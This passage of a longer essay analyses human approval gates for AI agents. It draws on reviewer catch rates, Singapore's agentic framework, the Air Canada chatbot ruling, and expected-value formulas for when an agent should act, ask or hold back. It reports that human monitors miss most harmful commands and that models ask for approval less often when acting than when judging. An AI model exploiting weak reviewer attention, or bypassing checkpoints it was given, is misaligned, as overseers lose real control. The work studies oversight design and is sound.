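One reply is that a duty to review can be valuable even when reviewers catch few errors. It gives the person affected somebody to appeal to and courts a standard to apply. Cigna's patients could sue partly because they had been promised a doctor's judgment. If the plans had let a program decide, spending 1.2 seconds per claim would not have broken any promise. Requiring strict proof could also keep out a system that is better than the officials it would replace, since nobody required those officials to prove their accuracy.

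This is a good argument for keeping a right to human review, but not for relying on that review as a safeguard without testing it. Green's demand for evidence is also easier to meet than it sounds. Anthropic and airport security agencies already test reviewers with planted dangers. An insurer could mix a few hundred wrongly flagged claims into its doctors' batches and count how many they caught. At 1.2 seconds per claim, they would almost certainly catch close to none. Public approval is harder to apply to private companies, but regulators could at least require them to publish the result.

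### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has come closest to asking for this kind of evidence from people who use agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and then to choose checkpoints for human approval.

The framework suggests checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It rightly makes approval depend on the action, although messages between colleagues rarely need it.

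The authority also recognises that approval can fail. It recommends making requests short and clear enough for a reviewer to understand, training reviewers to recognise common failures, and regularly auditing whether the oversight works. An audit would test whether people actually oversee the system effectively, which goes beyond Article 14's requirement that they be able to. The framework sets no pass mark, so an organisation could find that its reviewers miss most errors and change nothing. The food bank could set its own pass mark and stop relying on the officer's approval alone if the officer missed more than a quarter of planted errors.

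### Who answers for a chatbot

The law can also hold an organisation responsible for what its system does, whether or not anyone reviewed it. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

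Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected that idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

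Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, but the principle is sensible and creates better incentives than an exemption for reviewed text. An employee who approved the chatbot's answers unread would not have helped the airline much, because the customer would still have received false information. A check that corrected the answer would have saved the airline money. Under this principle, an organisation is free to choose whatever combination of people, software and limits prevents the most harm.

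Liability is also a weak safeguard, because few people will spend months pursuing C$812. If one misinformed customer in 100 did so, each wrong answer would cost the airline about C$8 on average, perhaps less than paying someone to check the chatbot's answers properly.

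## Calculating when an agent should act, ask or hold back

If each wrong answer from a chatbot costs an airline about C$8, the airline can compare that loss with the cost of checking an answer. The same comparison works for any approval gate, and it needs six numbers:

- p, the chance that an action is harmful
- L, the loss if a harmful action goes through
- h, the gate's catch rate
- c, the cost of reviewing one action
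- f, the gate's false-stop rate
- B, the value of a good action, which is lost if the gate wrongly stops it

A review saves p × h × L on average, because the action has to be harmful and the reviewer has to catch it. The review costs c every time, and with probability (1 − p) × f it also throws away a good action. So the gate pays when

p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Suppose a small online shop has an agent that emails customers, and one email in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour can glance at each email for 20 seconds, which costs $0.33, or check it against the order for three minutes, which costs $3. Assume for now that the reviewer never stops a good email. The 13.6 percent catch rate for the glance in the table comes from Anthropic's study of approval prompts. The 80 percent rate for the careful review is a guess, and all the inputs are illustrative.

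| Loss from a harmful email | Review | Average saving | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20-second glance | $0.68 | $0.33 | $0.35 |
| $5,000 | Three-minute check | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| $500 | 20-second glance | $0.07 | $0.33 | −$0.26 |
| $500 | Three-minute check | $0.40 | $3.00 | −$2.60 |

Both reviews are worth their cost at a loss of $5,000, and neither is at $500. The glance becomes worth its cost at a loss of about $2,450, and the careful check becomes the better choice at about $4,000. One agent could easily send emails on both sides of these thresholds, such as delivery updates and refund decisions, so the shop should do the calculation separately for each kind of email.

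False stops can make a review cost more than it saves. If good emails are worth $10 each and the reviewer wrongly stops 5 percent of them, each review costs another $0.50 on average. The careful check still gains $0.50, but the glance now loses $0.15.

The catch rate also depends on how many emails the reviewer sees. At the rates Anthropic measured, a glance at a $5,000 email saves $0.85 early in a session but only $0.25 late in it, which is less than the glance costs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, past some point, referring more actions to a person lets more harmful ones through, because each harmless referral uses up attention.

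### Choosing between a person and a program

The gate test compares having a gate with having none, but often the choice is whether a person or a machine should do the checking. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives an expected-value criterion for that choice. It requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both the person and the machine, the prior probability of a failure, and the benefit or harm from right and wrong decisions.

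With the cost of the review added, the expected cost per action of any checker is

p × (1 − h) × L + (1 − p) × f × B + c

The first term is the harm that gets past the checker, and the second is the good work the checker stops. Without a gate, the expected loss is p × L. A gate passes the gate test if its expected loss is lower than p × L.

Suppose a careful person catches 80 percent of harmful emails, wrongly stops 1 percent of good ones and costs $3 per email. A program catches only 60 percent, wrongly stops 2 percent and costs one cent. A good email is again worth $10, and one email in 1,000 is harmful. If a harmful email costs $5,000, the person's expected cost is $4.10 per email and the program's is $2.21. The program is the better choice despite making more errors of both kinds, because it is so cheap to run. If a harmful email costs $50,000, the person is the better choice, at $13.10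 per email against $20.21 for the program. Their expected costs are equal when a harmful email costs about $14,500.

Most organisations could not run this comparison today because they have tested their software but not their reviewers. They could measure the missing reviewer error rates by planting errors in the work being reviewed.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent could decide case by case whether to interrupt someone, instead of applying the same gate to every action. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out a rule for this in 1999. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

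An agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agent might send an email for its user, and p is now the probability that the user wants it sent. With illustrative numbers again, sending a wanted email is worth +1, sending an unwanted one is worth −20, and not sending is worth 0. Asking subtracts 0.2 for interrupting the user.

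Sending without asking is worth p − 20(1 − p), or 21p − 20, which beats doing nothing only if p is above 20/21, or about 0.95. If the user always answers correctly, an agent that asks will send only when the user wants it to, so asking is worth p − 0.2. The agent should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.99, and send without asking when p is above 0.99.

That wide middle range depends on the user answering correctly. Suppose the user still approves every wanted send but also approves 86.4 percent of unwanted ones, as the testers did with dangerous commands. Asking is then worth

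p − 0.2 − 0.864 × 20 × (1 − p), or 18.28p − 17.48

The expected value of asking is above zero only when p exceeds about 0.956, and at those values sending without asking is worth more. Asking is therefore never the best option, so the agent should hold back when p is below about 0.95 and act when it is above.

| Unwanted sends the user catches | Hold back below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
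| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.84 and 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.93 and 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 13.6% | 0.95 | Never | 0.95 |

With these utilities, asking is worthwhile for some values of p if the user catches more than 21 percent of unwanted sends. The second row seems the most useful guide for a real office. Even with a fairly careful user, an agent that is only 70 percent sure should drop the idea, because the user would let a fifth of its bad suggestions go out.

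An agent that can't rely on an answer often has a milder option. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz calls this "doing less" but doing it correctly. For an email agent, the equivalent is to save a draft, which is little trouble to the user if unwanted. LookOut changed only the user's own calendar, where a wrong guess was a nuisance, so its designers could set a much lower threshold for acting than would suit an agent that writes to customers.

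### What a question costs

The penalty for asking depends on what the user is doing. If the user is busy and the penalty for an interruption is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the range in which the agent should ask a careful user shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.975. LookOut allowed for this by waiting before it offered help with scheduling. Horvitz's team found that people spent more time on long messages before they were ready for help, so the program timed its offers by the length of the message.

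*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a robot that has to repair a failure and can ask a person whose answer may be wrong. With the default penalties, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is less than about 59 percent likely to be right. If the penalty for asking is a third of the default, the threshold rises to 82 percent. If it is about three times the default, the robot should never ask.

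An agent can also search for an answer before asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy person. The agent should ask at once if the penalty for asking is low, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8 units, and after six if it is 60. The food bank's agent could sensibly check the events calendar before asking the officer for the date of the Christmas raffle.

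Uncertainty alone is a poor reason for an agent to ask a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a better rule, which is to refer a case to a person when the agent's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus any loss from asking. If neither the agent nor the officer knows whether a donor wants to stay anonymous, asking the officer won't help, and someone has to ask the donor. The paper also notes that a referral is most valuable before the agent commits itself, since side effects may build up as it continues. For example, asking who should receive an appeal is much more useful before the agent sends the first email than after it has sent a thousand.

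All this assumes that an agent will follow its thresholds. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested models on 156 invented scenarios, first having them judge a proposed action and separately letting them act. Every model stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging. A developer who tests an agent with a questionnaire could therefore overestimate how often it will ask in use. A checkpoint in the software avoids this problem.

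### Delay, and what software releases show about it

The gate test leaves out the cost of waiting for approval unless c includes it. Suppose the shop's careful check costs $3 and saves $4, but each email waits four hours for a reviewer, and each hour of delay costs the shop 50 cents because customers get impatient. The check then costs $5 in total, which is $1 more than it saves.

Many software companies require a committee, often called a change advisory board, or a senior manager to approve changes to a live system. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), from a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or with technology teams. It sorted them into four performance groups by how often their organisation released software, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes caused problems and how quickly the team recovered.

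People whose organisation required this kind of outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. Two of the four measures are about speed, so a committee that meets once a week would lower a team's scores on those even if it made releases safer. More importantly, DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

DORA also found support for the explanation that more approvals slow releases down, so teams release larger batches less often, and larger batches fail more. Suppose each of ten changes has a 1 percent chance of breaking something. Released together, they have nearly a 10 percent chance of causing a problem, and if something breaks, engineers have to search all ten for the cause. If the changes were released separately, engineers would usually know at once which one to undo.

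The survey can't show that approval boards cause any of this. Respondents described their organisations at one point in time, and a company with many failures may have set up a board because of them. DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, so it probably missed companies that know little about modern release methods. The link between approval processes and performance also met a looser standard of statistical significance than most links in the study.

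Incident records from banks and other financial firms don't rely on people's impressions. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed more than a million technology changes that firms made in 2019. The firms' review boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected nothing all year. Yet 3.8 percent of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6 percent of all changes.

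The FCA was right to question how much the boards achieved, but, as with Claude Code's prompts, a high approval rate is weak evidence that nobody is checking. The higher incident rate doesn't show how much the boards achieved either, because major changes are more complex and nobody knows how many would have failed without a board. Like DORA, the review found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. It also found that firms with longer-established governance arrangements did better, which is a reason not to read either study as a case against oversight.

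DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch faults early. *Streamlining change approval* adds that treating all changes equally keeps people from concentrating on the risky ones. For an agent, this probably means that someone close to the work should approve small actions quickly. A manager who reviews a week's drafts every Friday adds delay and has to read them all in one sitting.

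### Five kinds of gate

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that people can check an agent's work at several points, which differ in the information they provide, the delay they add and the work they require. The table compares five designs for handling 1,000 of the shop's emails, including one that would cost the shop $5,000 if sent. Careful checks again take three minutes each and catch 80 percent of bad emails. The other catch rates, except the one for the glance, are assumptions. The totals leave out delay and the value of any good emails that a gate stops.

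| Design | What happens | Cost of checking | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | Every email goes out | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Per-item approval, glance | A person sees every email for 20 seconds | $333 | $4,320 | $4,653 |
| Per-item approval, careful | A person checks every email | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Plan approval | A person spends five minutes on each of 50 plans and catches 40% | $250 | $3,000 | $3,250 |
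| Veto window | A person carefully checks half the emails before they go | $1,500 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Sampling before sending | A person carefully checks a random tenth | $300 | $4,600 | $4,900 |
| Classifier that escalates | A program flags 89% of harmful and 1% of good emails, and a person carefully checks those | $43 | $1,440 | $1,483 |

Careful per-item approval does reasonably well in the table only on the assumption that the reviewer stays careful through 50 hours of work containing one harmful email. If the reviewer's chance of catching that email fell below 60 percent, the shop would do better with no approval step. The approval prompt may also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems agents caused with users' files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In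 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Plan approval takes little review time per action because one decision covers many actions. With these costs, it would beat careful per-item approval if it caught more than a quarter of the harm. It is good at catching errors of intention, such as writing to the wrong group of customers, but nearly useless against a wrong figure in a single email. It also needs software that holds the agent to the plan.

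The value of a veto window depends almost entirely on whether anyone checks the emails before they go out, so the shop should schedule them for when someone is on duty.

Sampling comes out worst because it takes a tenth of the work of careful approval and gives a tenth of the benefit. If reviewing an email is worthwhile, the shop should review all emails of that kind, and otherwise none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an exception, in which errors spread through unreviewed actions. For example, an agent that invents a refund policy and saves it in its notes may repeat it in every later email. In the paper's worked example, the harm from one unreviewed action starts at a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The paper presents this as a conceptual model, and the exact share depends on how fast errors are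 assumed to spread.

Checking a sample of the agent's completed actions also helps estimate how often it is wrong. The reviewer should compare each result with the original records, because the agent's own account of its steps is hard to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who read a long list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

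The classifier that escalates is by far the cheapest design in the table. It sends the reviewer about 11 emails, one in 12 of them harmful, so the reviewer has time and reason to check each one carefully. However, the reviewer releases a fifth of the harmful emails that the classifier stopped. If the classifier blocked every email it flagged, the expected loss would fall from $1,440 to $550, but the shop would lose about ten good emails. Escalating is therefore better only if a good email is worth more than about $92. The shop should let the classifier block flagged delivery updates, but pay a person to review a flagged reply that might save a large order.

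A classifier should also have a different threshold when a person reviews its output. In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Sorkin and Woods modelled such a pair and found that the threshold that best balances catches and false alarms for the machine alone isn't the best one for the pair. A later study, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation*, cites their finding that the pair may beat a person alone only when the machine's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

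Even with a good threshold, people make poor use of a machine's advice. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, people with an automated aid did far worse than an ideal combination of their judgment and the aid's would have. An organisation should therefore measure the catch rate of the person and the classifier working together, because it can't safely calculate that rate from their separate scores.

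### Where the calculation fails

The least certain input is usually p. The careful check of a $5,000 email breaks even when about one email in 1,300 is harmful. By the rule of three, which Utah's prescribing pilot illustrated, the shop would need about 4,000 emails with no harm found to be confident that the rate was below that. After 500 clean emails, the check could still be worth anything from nothing to $24. Until the shop has better evidence, it makes sense to keep checking the emails that could cost most.

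An agent's confidence is a poor substitute for this evidence. In the sending example, an agent that is 99.5 percent sure should act without asking. But if agents with that much confidence are right only 95 percent of the time, acting is slightly worse on average than doing nothing. Developers can test for this overconfidence by comparing an agent's stated confidence with how often its users wanted the action.

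Expected loss alone is a poor guide to rare disasters. A one in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000 and a one in a million chance of losing $5 million both have an expected loss of $5, but a small charity could survive only the smaller loss. No realistic amount of testing could confirm a rate of one in a million. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss decision criteria other than expected value. One sensible alternative is to rule out any action that could ruin the organisation, however unlikely that outcome is.

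Software can enforce such a rule. Claude Code's auto mode has "hard denies", which its classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Reducing L is often easier still. The food bank could send its newsletter to 400 subscribers first and to the other 3,600 the next day. If somebody reports a wrong donation total that evening, the mistake will have reached only a tenth of the readers. This would do little for an error that subscribers can't detect.

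The calculation also overstates the value of a second check if both checks tend to miss the same things. Suppose the shop has a classifier that catches 89 percent of harmful emails, and a reviewer then spends 20 seconds on each email it allows. If the reviewer still caught 13.6 percent of the harmful emails the classifier missed, the review would save about 7 cents an email. At the much lower rate in Anthropic's study, where people and the classifier often missed the same commands, it would save 3 cents and cost 33. A second check is worth more if it uses different evidence, such as the customer's order or the bank's record of the refund.

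Finally, whoever does the calculation may leave out other people's losses. If a harmful email costs $5,000 in total but the shop bears only $100 of it, a careful check saves the shop 8 cents and costs it $3. The shop will skip the check, even though it would reduce everyone's combined losses by $4. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that deploying AI without verifying its work can be rational for the deployer for this reason, and that pricing liability properly would help correct the problem. MJ Rathbun's operator is an extreme case because, being anonymous, they stood to lose almost nothing from an attack on Scott Shambaugh.

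Some trades are unacceptable even when the calculation counts everyone's losses. A photograph that identifies someone at the food bank might raise more in donations than any reasonable estimate of the harm to that person, but the charity would receive the money and the person would bear a risk they never agreed to. The charity should require the person's written consent before the agent can use the photograph, regardless of the calculated benefit.
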